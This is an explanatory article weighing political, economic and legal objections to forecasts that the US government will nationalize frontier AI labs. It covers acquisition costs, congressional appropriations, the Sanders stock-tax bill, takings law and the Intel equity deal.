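# Political and economic objections to the forecast that the US will nationalize its AI labs

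## The takeover forecast and what counts as nationalization

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or industry to government ownership. The United States has seldom done it, and mostly in wars or financial crises. Since 2024, though, several researchers, executives and politicians have predicted or proposed some version of it for the country's frontier labs, the companies or divisions that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plausibility of the prediction depends heavily on what counts as nationalization, because a government can own part of a company without running it, or direct much of its work without owning any of it.

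### The forecast

The best-known version of this forecast comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner considered it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would exist by 2027. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would approve trillions of dollars in spending on chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wrote that he expected this to happen but wished it were otherwise.

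His reasoning starts from military power. He argued that once AI systems become much smarter than people, a lead of a few months could decide a war, and no government would leave that power to the chief executive of a start-up, any more than it would leave nuclear weapons to one. He also thought China could steal the models from start-ups more or less at will, and that only the state could supply the vetting, secure buildings and guards to prevent this. Competing labs would also be tempted to skimp on safety just when a few months' delay mattered most. To explain how a slow-moving government could come to act, he pointed to early 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting the country within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expected a similarly sudden change after frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make biological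 weapons, or after the discovery of Chinese infiltration in the labs.

The Covid comparison is good evidence that Congress can spend enormous sums quickly once it is scared, but weaker evidence that the government would take over AI labs. In 2020 the government mostly sent money to households and firms, and it bought vaccines under contract from drug companies, which stayed private.

Some people who run AI companies nevertheless take the idea seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mused in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project (quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months telling fellow executives "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026). Neither man was describing a government plan. Karp's warning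 was partly a complaint about companies that lay off workers, attribute the layoffs to AI and enjoy the rise in their share price.

### Where ownership ends and control begins

Formal nationalization means that the government acquires title to a company, or a controlling share of it, and can appoint its management. Control without ownership means that the government directs a private company's important decisions through licences, contracts, orders or vetoes. The boundary between the two is blurred. In a study of how developing countries took over foreign-owned assets, M. L. Williams placed nationalization "somewhere along a continuum" of policies towards the private sector. Five arrangements show why classification is difficult.

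The US government owns 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and is its largest single shareholder, as Klaassen notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). But the stake is passive. It brings no board seat and no right to information, and the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, describes this as "ownership without governance". This minority stake meets neither definition. A president can still put pressure on the company. Before the government held any shares, Trump called for the dismissal of Intel's chief executive, who then hurried to the White House, and the share issue followed, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Any control came from the presidency, and the shares added little to it.

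A golden share is a special share that lets the government veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns. The Trump administration has one in U.S. Steel and used it within months to overrule a planned pause in steel production at the company's plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to the Cato Institute, U.S. Steel had intended to keep paying the workers there, so the dispute was about production rather than wages. A golden share gives the government control without ownership, but that control is limited, since the government can use a veto to keep a plant open but not to make the company build a new one. At an AI lab, the government's control would depend on which decisions it could veto. A veto over moving the headquarters abroad would not affect research, but a veto over model releases and large training runs would let the government block the most important choices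 a lab makes.

If the government held half the shares and half the board seats, it would be hard to say whether the lab had been nationalized. An owner with 50 per cent plus one share can normally win every ordinary vote, elect the board and, through the board, choose the chief executive. With exactly half of each, the government could block almost any decision but would nearly always need private support to make one. To replace the chief executive, for example, it would need the vote of at least one director from the private side. Control would depend on who has the casting vote, which decisions need more than a simple majority, and whether the founders keep shares with extra votes.

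Commentators have disagreed in this way about a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. His *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposes giving the public voting rights and board seats. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the plan as nationalization (Fortune, 2026). Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), a criticism from the left, described the labs under the plan as "half-nationalized". The World Socialist Web Site (2026) said it was not nationalization, because the same executives and investors would go on running the companies with the state as a junior partner. By the definitions above, the plan is borderline, and one more government director on each board would make it formal nationalization.

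Even then, the government might control less than it expected. The economist Cecilia Rikap has objected to the American nationalization proposals, arguing that ownership does not equal control. Jacobin (2026) contrasts her objection with its other contributors' enthusiasm. As majority shareholder, the government could dismiss a lab's managers, but it would still depend on the engineers who know how the models work, and they could resign.

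A government-owned laboratory run by a contractor looks private to its staff, because a company or university employs them and manages the work. The government owns the buildings and equipment and can end the contract. The United States runs most of its nuclear weapons laboratories this way. The practice goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, whose plants, laboratories and staff passed to a new Atomic Energy Commission after the war. OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, cites the commission as a warning against nationalizing AI, arguing that it put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. This objection concerns how the government used its laboratories and doesn't address how they became public.

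Whether a government-owned AI lab counts as nationalized depends on its origin. If the government took ownership of an existing lab, that would be formal nationalization, even if it hired the old managers to run the lab and employees noticed no other change. A new lab built by the government would be a public AI project but not a nationalization.

If a company needs a licence before it releases a new model, the government controls that one decision without owning any shares. The company keeps its property and profits, but it cannot sell the model until an agency approves. In Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like*, a June 2026 Fast Company magazine article, Charles Jennings, an AI strategist who favours such a system, compares it to drug approval, in which companies own their inventions but must convince experts that a product is safe before they sell it.

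The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. It stops short of a licence because developers take part voluntarily, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. Outsiders can't easily judge how voluntary this is in practice, because the framework behind the order was still confidential in September, when a coalition asked the president to release it in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. If a company that refused review could expect to lose federal contracts, the arrangement would work much like a licence.

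### What the critics dispute

Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Project* that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though he allowed that it might. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. He thought this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies are allowed to make components for nuclear weapons but not to possess a finished one. So the forecast is mainly of very strong government control without ownership. Shareholders might keep their shares while the government decided what the merged lab built and who could enter the building.

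This narrows the disagreement with his critics. Cheng and Katzke (2024), two researchers in AI governance, thought the government was unlikely to consolidate frontier AI development under its control, for legal, political and practical reasons. They noted that the industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of workers, and that some labs were deeply integrated into much larger companies, such as Google and Meta, whose shareholders would fight a takeover. They also thought policymakers would be afraid of ending the competition between labs, which policymakers credit for America's lead. But they expected government control to grow steadily as worries about national security grew. They called this "soft nationalization" and listed thirteen groups of policy levers for it, from inspections and approval of large training runs to government appointment of executives.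 The term is a little broader than control without ownership, because it also includes government shareholdings.

Cheng and Katzke differ from Aschenbrenner mainly on the form and speed of government control. He imagined a single merged project forming within a year or two of a shock, while they imagined separate companies under increasing controls, with full public ownership as a last resort. Their argument is strongest if officials continue to treat AI as an important industry with some military uses. An administration convinced that superintelligence was imminent, and that whoever built it would dominate the world, might find ways around the legal and financial obstacles that look solid now. Even so, it is unclear what ownership would add for a government that could already decide what a lab trains, whom it hires and to whom it sells. Officials are also unlikely to become that alarmed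 overnight, so they would probably try milder controls first and learn whether those were enough.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, drew a similar line when Ufberg interviewed him in June 2026. He said that there are degrees of nationalization and that the purest version, in which the government simply buys the company, is "going nowhere". In his view, the labs have become too expensive, and the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He thought it much more likely that Washington would shape the labs through government procurement, export controls and security designations. He also saw a plausible case for a public fund that would hold part of the gains from AI.

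### Four separate claims

The political and economic case against formal nationalization rests on four claims. The first is that the labs would cost more than Congress would appropriate. The second is that the technology industry has the money and political connections to stop a takeover. The third is that the public does not want nationalization, because Americans distrust state ownership. The fourth is that the government does not need to own the labs, because it can get what it wants from them by contract or by order.

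People who doubt the forecast often treat these objections as one, but any of them can fail while the others hold. OpenAI has proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The government would not pay for those shares, so the objection about money does not apply to them, but the offer is not evidence of whether voters would accept a federal majority stake. Public opinion could also shift without weakening the industry's lobbyists. Trump suggested in June that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success, Fortune reported. The claim that the government does not need ownership would fail if a lab defied an order and the courts sided with the lab, even if the lab's price had not changed.

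Any one of the four obstacles would be enough to prevent a takeover if it were strong enough, so someone who expects formal nationalization has to answer all of them. The best reply is that a single event could weaken all four, even though they are logically separate. After a catastrophic attack carried out with AI, Congress might fund a takeover, lobbyists might stop opposing it, voters might demand action, and contracts might seem inadequate. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid is an argument of this kind.

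The objections also differ in how many forms of government control they rule out. The price of the labs is no obstacle to a licensing requirement, which costs the Treasury very little, but Aschenbrenner's project needs trillions of dollars from Congress even if every lab keeps its shareholders. Industry lobbying can defeat a licensing requirement as well as a purchase. People who distrust state ownership may still accept safety rules for private companies. The claim that the government does not need to own the labs rules out the least, since it assumes that Washington can already control them, or soon could.

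The frontier labs are still privately owned in early December 2026, although Trump said in the autumn that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 3 December, his AI task force and the heads of AI companies set the first deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

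## Private AI spending compared with what Congress could appropriate

The objection about money is that a takeover of the frontier labs would require federal money on the scale of private AI spending, and that Congress will not appropriate nearly that much. An appropriation is a law that lets the government spend money for a stated purpose. If both claims are true, the government will not buy the labs. It might still acquire shares through a tax, a gift or by converting grants into equity, so the objection applies only to a takeover near the market price.

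### What companies spend and what the government spends

Large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), an August briefing for members of Congress by the Congressional Research Service. The briefing projects close to $600 billion of AI-related investment in the United States in 2026.

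Company results since then suggest higher spending. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times the level of two years ago, as Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

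These totals overstate AI spending somewhat because they cover the companies' investment worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. Only about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud division.

The table compares the companies' spending with the federal budget and with two past government projects. The budget figures are projections for fiscal 2026 from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The project figures come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Berg and Ho took each project's share of GDP in its peak year and applied it to today's economy.

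| | Billions of dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All federal discretionary spending, 2026 | 1,880 | 5.9% |
| Defence spending, 2026 | 885 | 2.8% |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720–740 | 2.3% |
| NASA in the peak year of Apollo, scaled to today's GDP | 244 | 0.8% |
| Federal research and development, recent years | roughly 200 | 0.6% |
| Manhattan Project in its peak year, scaled to today's GDP | 122 | 0.4% |

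Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, unlike programmes such as Social Security that pay out automatically. To match the four companies' AI spending, Congress would have to increase discretionary spending by almost two fifths, which is nearly as much as the entire defence budget. It would then be spending more than three times as much on AI as it now spends on research of every kind.

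The historical comparison depends on how one adjusts the costs. Adjusted only for inflation, the entire Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion and Apollo somewhat more than $250 billion. These totals look small beside Berg and Ho's figures for a single year because the economy has grown so much since. Share of GDP is a better guide to political effort because it measures how much else the country gave up. Private AI spending is larger on both measures. In three months the four companies spent about six times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project and most of that of Apollo.

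### Buying a lab, running it and building for it

Total capital expenditure is a poor estimate of what a takeover would cost, because the government could own OpenAI without buying the cloud companies' data centres, which serve millions of customers. The government would have to buy the company once and cover its losses every year. The new data centres OpenAI needs would add costs over many years, though private firms might continue to pay for their construction.

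OpenAI is a convenient example because it is a standalone company. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and in November they put in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. When the government takes private property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which courts normally set at market value, so the whole company would cost around $1.25 trillion. According to the Congressional Budget Office, Congress has provided $1.76 trillion for all discretionary programmes in 2026, including $903 billion for defence. Buying OpenAI would therefore cost about 70 per cent of all discretionary funding, or nearly 1.4 times the defence portion.

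A bare majority of the shares would cost about $625 billion at the same valuation. The real price could be quite different, because the November round was to sell less than 2 per cent of the company, and the price of a small stake is weak evidence of the price of the whole. Buyers usually pay extra for control, but a credible threat of nationalization might lower the price before any purchase.

The running losses are much smaller. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate the government would have to cover about $44 billion a year, or 5 per cent of the defence budget. The loss is growing. It was $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in the whole of 2025, according to accounts obtained by journalists and summarized in Cape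 Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Adjusted losses also tend to leave out pay in the form of shares. Employees of a wholly government-owned lab would get no shares, so the government would have to make up the difference in cash or lose people. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, wrote *A critique of the call for public AI* in response to a 2024 proposal for the government to build its own AI systems. He ridicules the hope of hiring experts cheaply because they believe in the mission, and he doubts that bigger salaries would keep them without a clear purpose and a workplace that supports its best performers.

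OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres by July, according to Deutscher. Spread evenly, they would come to $133 billion a year over five years or $83 billion a year over eight. Adding these sums to the operating loss would count some spending twice, because rented computing becomes an operating cost once the company uses it. Buying OpenAI would also give the government few data centres. Cape Fear Advisors found that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, so the government would still be Microsoft's customer.

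Under the five-year assumption, the first year of a takeover would cost between $1.3 trillion and $1.43 trillion. Even at the top of that range, the purchase price makes up almost nine tenths of the total. In later years the government would pay between $44 billion and $177 billion a year, depending on how far the two kinds of cost overlap and whether losses keep growing. The upper figure is a fifth of present defence spending, which is a lot for one laboratory but far less than the $720 billion that makes the objection so striking at first.

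Anthropic has had a public share price since 19 November, but the cost of buying the company is still hard to determine. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values it at $1.3 trillion using the closing price of $97 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts it above $2 trillion at that day's high of $114.99. The difference in share price is too small to explain the gap. The lower valuation implies about 13.4 billion shares and the higher one more than 17 billion, probably because the higher one includes shares that employees and holders of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) have a right to claim. A government buying the whole company would have to pay those people too, bringing the price to about $1.7 trillion at $97 a share.

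The government could not get control of Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock market. The company sold only about 980 million shares (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and its seven founders keep most of the power through special classes of shares (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Google DeepMind has no share price of its own because it is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023, and DeepMind's models now run in Google's search engine and many of its other products. An appraiser could start from the price of a rival such as OpenAI, the cost of rebuilding the lab, or the profit Alphabet would lose without it. These methods might produce values that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. When the government takes part of a piece of land, American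 courts also award compensation for damage to the rest, and Alphabet would surely demand something similar for its search and cloud businesses.

Separating DeepMind from Alphabet would be harder still. DeepMind trains its models on Google's own chips, in data centres that also serve Google's other businesses. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald. Outsiders could not easily tell which of these belong to DeepMind. If the government took the researchers and models but not the chips and data centres, it would have to rent them from Alphabet. DeepMind also has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, where an American seizure order would have no force. The government could avoid these problems by buying all of Alphabet, but that would cost far more and would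 include unrelated businesses such as YouTube.

### What Congress will spend in an emergency

The second premise is true of ordinary years but much less secure in a crisis. On 20 September 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for authority to buy $700 billion of bad assets from banks. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill nine days later, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. In 2020 Congress moved faster and spent more. The CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, was worth about $2.2 trillion. Senators introduced it on 19 March, the Senate passed it without a dissenting vote, and Trump signed it on 27 March.

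Scaled to today's GDP, the 2008 authorization would be about $1.5 trillion and the CARES Act more than $3 trillion. Congress has twice approved sums of that scale, each time within two weeks, and either would be enough to buy OpenAI at its current valuation. The amount alone would not stop Congress from approving such a purchase, but the choice of recipients might. CARES Act money reached every congressional district, whereas most of the money for OpenAI would go to a few investors, some of them among the richest companies in the world.

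The 2008 law is the closer parallel because the government bought assets, which it could later sell. The Treasury eventually paid out about $440 billion and recovered most of it. The law required budget officials to record the government's expected loss on the assets instead of their full price. If Congress applied this rule to an AI lab and officials judged the price fair, the recorded cost of buying it could be small.

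The Treasury would still have to borrow the cash. The federal debt is about $32 trillion, so buying OpenAI for $1.25 trillion would add 4 per cent to it. At the 4.1 per cent interest rate that the Congressional Budget Office forecasts for ten-year Treasury notes in 2026, the government would pay about $51 billion a year in extra interest, on top of the more than $1 trillion it already pays. The United States could afford this, but enough members of Congress would have to think it worth doing when the debt is already about as large as the economy. Congress has accepted large deficits so far. *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reports that the government borrowed $2.0 trillion in the first eleven months of fiscal 2026.

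A president has also asked for AI money outside an emergency. Trump's budget request for 2027 includes $1.5 trillion for defence, of which $350 billion is mainly for the defence industrial base and new technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure, the Congressional Budget Office reports. That package is larger than Apollo's peak year, even after scaling for growth. The request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Democrats will control both chambers next year, as Stan notes, and are unlikely to use it on Trump's behalf.

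A nationalized lab would need money every year, including years in which nothing frightening had happened, and Congress would find that harder to sustain than a single emergency vote. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, and Congress was already cutting it by the time of the first Moon landing three years later.

Berg and Ho tried to work out what a sustained effort on Apollo's scale would buy. They imagined a project that the US government starts, that pools private companies' computing resources, and that spends a share of GDP similar to that of Apollo or the Manhattan Project at their peaks. They used the larger figure, $244 billion a year for three years. They assumed ample money and political support because they wanted to find the physical limits.

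Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power each year. They also assumed that the project would use all its chips to train one model for 100 days, at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. This gave about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second method, based on the growth of the chipmaker Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on the output of new gas-fired power stations.

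Private spending now exceeds the budget in this estimate. In July 2025, the Apollo figure of $244 billion a year was close to what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on AI hardware anyway. Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, and the four big companies together will spend three times the Apollo figure. A government project on that scale would spend much less than the private sector as a whole, though it could still put more into one model than any single lab does.

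Berg and Ho's point about pooling has held up better. They estimated that putting existing chips under one organization would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five, and bring progress forward by about a year even without other help. To pool chips, the government needs authority over existing ones more than it needs new ones. It would have to compensate the owners, but it could rent or requisition the chips for a few months without buying any labs. A government in a hurry might well prefer this form of control without ownership to a purchase.

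### How much a lab could pay for itself

The first premise also leaves out the labs' revenue from customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million, Nolan reports. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. Its day-to-day operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion, according to Dina. If the government had owned Anthropic during those months, Congress might not have needed to appropriate anything for its running costs.

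OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Part of the difference in revenue is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. But OpenAI also has operating losses, and a government owner would have to cover them or cut the lab's spending.

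Neither lab could pay for its expansion out of current income. Anthropic has about $800 billion of commitments, mostly for future computing, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public, which would cover a tenth of those commitments. The government could not sell shares in a wholly owned lab to the public without giving up part of its ownership, but the lab could borrow. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, has sold bonds backed by its own revenue since 1960. Lenders to an AI lab would want a higher interest rate or a federal guarantee, since nobody knows what its chips and models will be worth in ten years, and a guarantee would return the risk to taxpayers.

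Cloud companies could also keep building data centres and renting them to the lab, which would spare Congress most of the capital cost for as long as the companies had the money. Fitzgerald found that the four largest had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the past year, 70 per cent less than in the year before, and that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter. If investors lost faith in AI, the government could buy the labs for less but would have to spend more to keep them running, to replace the lost private funding.

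A takeover might also drive customers away. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and five customers account for about a quarter of it, according to Nolan. Foreign companies might hesitate to send confidential documents to a lab owned by the US government. Those losses would be modest if the lab kept selling much the same products under the same managers.

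Aschenbrenner's project would give up far more revenue. Chips that are training a new model can't serve customers at the same time, and a lab that treated its best models as military secrets couldn't sell them. A government that bought a lab and kept its business running might need fairly little from Congress after the purchase. If it closed the business to concentrate on a race with China, it would need something like the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide.

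## How the government could acquire shares without paying for them

The price of a lab matters only if the government has to pay it. Sanders wants a tax that AI companies would pay in stock. The Trump administration got its stake in Intel in exchange for grants that Intel was already expecting, and OpenAI has offered to give shares away. None of these methods needs a new appropriation, but they differ considerably in how much of a company they could give the government. The stock tax could give it the most, but the government might then owe compensation.

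### A tax paid in stock

Sanders's plan became a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on 18 June 2026. It covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Those receipts can come from developing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly half as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. They can also come from running large AI data centres, making the chips and equipment for them, or building advanced robots, so Nvidia, like OpenAI, would owe the tax.

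A company would pay by creating new shares. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that a company cannot pay the tax with existing shares. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would hold half of the 200. Private shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The government would also receive half of every class of shares, including the special classes that give Anthropic's founders most of the power.

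The bill would also give companies that combine AI with other business 90 days to separate the two, and the tax would then apply only to the AI company. That company could not share directors or enter joint ventures with a non-AI company. Alphabet would therefore have to split off Google DeepMind, and 90 days is very little time to divide a company of that size. Because the bill counts data centres as AI businesses, DeepMind might keep the use of its chips, but Google's search engine would have to buy its AI from a company that Alphabet no longer owned.

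A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate confirmation, from lists supplied by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weaker than it looks, since the Supreme Court has recently let presidents dismiss members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

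The commission would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors to each board as those votes allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions and push for better policies. With half the votes, it could block decisions alone but would usually need support from private shareholders to get policies adopted.

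The government could end up with more than half of a company's shares in two ways. If a company underpaid the tax, the bill would calculate the penalty by replacing 50 per cent with 60, evidently to give the government a clear majority. A company could also accidentally give the government a majority by buying back shares. If it bought back 10 of the 100 privately held shares in the earlier example, the government would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or almost 53 per cent, and the bill would not require the government to return any. Most companies would presumably pay the tax in full and avoid such buybacks. But a Congress willing to pass a 50 per cent tax could as easily set the rate at 51 per cent, so a stock tax can achieve formal nationalization.

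The bill would not create Aschenbrenner's project, because it forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete, and a merger of the leading labs would be an extreme case of coordination. Congress would have to change that rule before the commission could vote for a merger.

Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations and that a 5 per cent annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But if $7 trillion is half the companies' combined value, the total is $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for less than a fifth of that even at November's prices. Most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, cloud businesses and other companies that are not frontier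 labs.

The fund would also have trouble raising the cash. The bill authorizes Congress to appropriate 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but the shares produce money only if the companies pay dividends or the commission sells some. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay their private shareholders another $350 billion, and OpenAI is still making losses. If the commission instead sold a twentieth of its shares to fund the payments to households, the government's holding would fall from 50 to 47.5 per cent in the first year, and larger payments would reduce its voting power further.

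BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

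### Tax or taking

The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, already calls the transfer a seizure of property. The government must pay just compensation when it takes property, but not when it collects a tax. If the courts ruled that the transfer was a taking, the government would have to pay something like $625 billion for half of OpenAI, as much as if it had bought the shares.

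Supporters of the bill can cite many Supreme Court decisions that distinguish taxes from takings. In 1880 the Court said that a tax for a public purpose, however heavy, is not a taking, and in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) it treated the point as beyond dispute. A rate of 50 per cent would not disqualify the tax either, since the top federal estate tax rate was 77 per cent for more than three decades. The Constitution does not require people to pay taxes in money, and stock is a sensible way to collect this one because OpenAI could not raise $625 billion in cash. The government also would not take any shares from existing shareholders.

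The companies' best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to support prices required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one season. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to pay, even though the growers were entitled to a share of any profit the government made from selling the raisins. Opponents of a stock tax could argue that it resembles the raisin programme more than an income tax, because the government would demand a fixed fraction of a particular asset. They could add that votes and board seats are not revenue, and that a government that only wanted money could accept cash or non-voting shares.

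Taxes on property also face a constitutional problem. Congress must divide a "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their population, which makes a national wealth tax close to unworkable. An excise, a tax on an activity, is exempt from this rule, which is probably why the bill calls its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for a federal tax on doing business as a corporation, but that tax varied with a company's income. Under the Sanders bill, a company with $201 million of AI sales would give up half its shares, and so would one with $50 billion, which makes the levy look more like a tax on ownership.

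The raisin decision makes the bill vulnerable, chiefly because the government would gain power over the companies as well as money. A 5 per cent levy, payable in cash or non-voting stock, would be much easier to defend as a tax but would give the government almost no control. Two law professors had proposed a tax payable in stock before Sanders did. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a tax scholar, said their approach would not give the government a controlling stake, according to The Financial Express. The government would be most likely to have to pay for the shares if it used the tax to take control.

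Even a company with a strong case might have to hand over the shares before a court heard it. An 1867 law generally stops courts from blocking a federal tax before the government collects it, so a company usually has to pay and then sue for a refund. Shareholders might find it hard to sue on their own. The government received almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG when it rescued the company in 2008, and a large shareholder later claimed compensation for the dilution of its stake. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to bring it. Under the Sanders bill, the decision to sue would fall to a board on which government appointees could hold half the seats.

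### Grants exchanged for shares

The government acquired its Intel shares without a tax or new money. Intel had won several billion dollars in grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised chip factories in the United States, but had not yet received all of it. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted the unpaid grants, together with an award from a defence programme, into a shareholding worth about $8.9 billion, according to Morin's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's offer. Tom's Hardware reports that the government got 9.9 per cent of the company at $20.47 a share. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business.

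The government thus paid for its shares with money that Congress had already appropriated for something else. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that federal money exchanged for stakes in this way often came with no ownership conditions at first. Intel could have refused, but it would have risked losing grants it was counting on while the president was calling for its chief executive to go. In return, the government agreed to be a passive shareholder. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that most chip stocks had also risen.

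The same method would give the government very little of a frontier lab. At OpenAI's November valuation, $8.9 billion would buy about 0.7 per cent of the company. Even the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act set aside for factory grants would buy only about 3 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their money mainly from private investors and customers, so the government has no large sum of unpaid aid to convert into shares. Pentagon contracts don't provide such a sum, because the government gets a service in return for that money.

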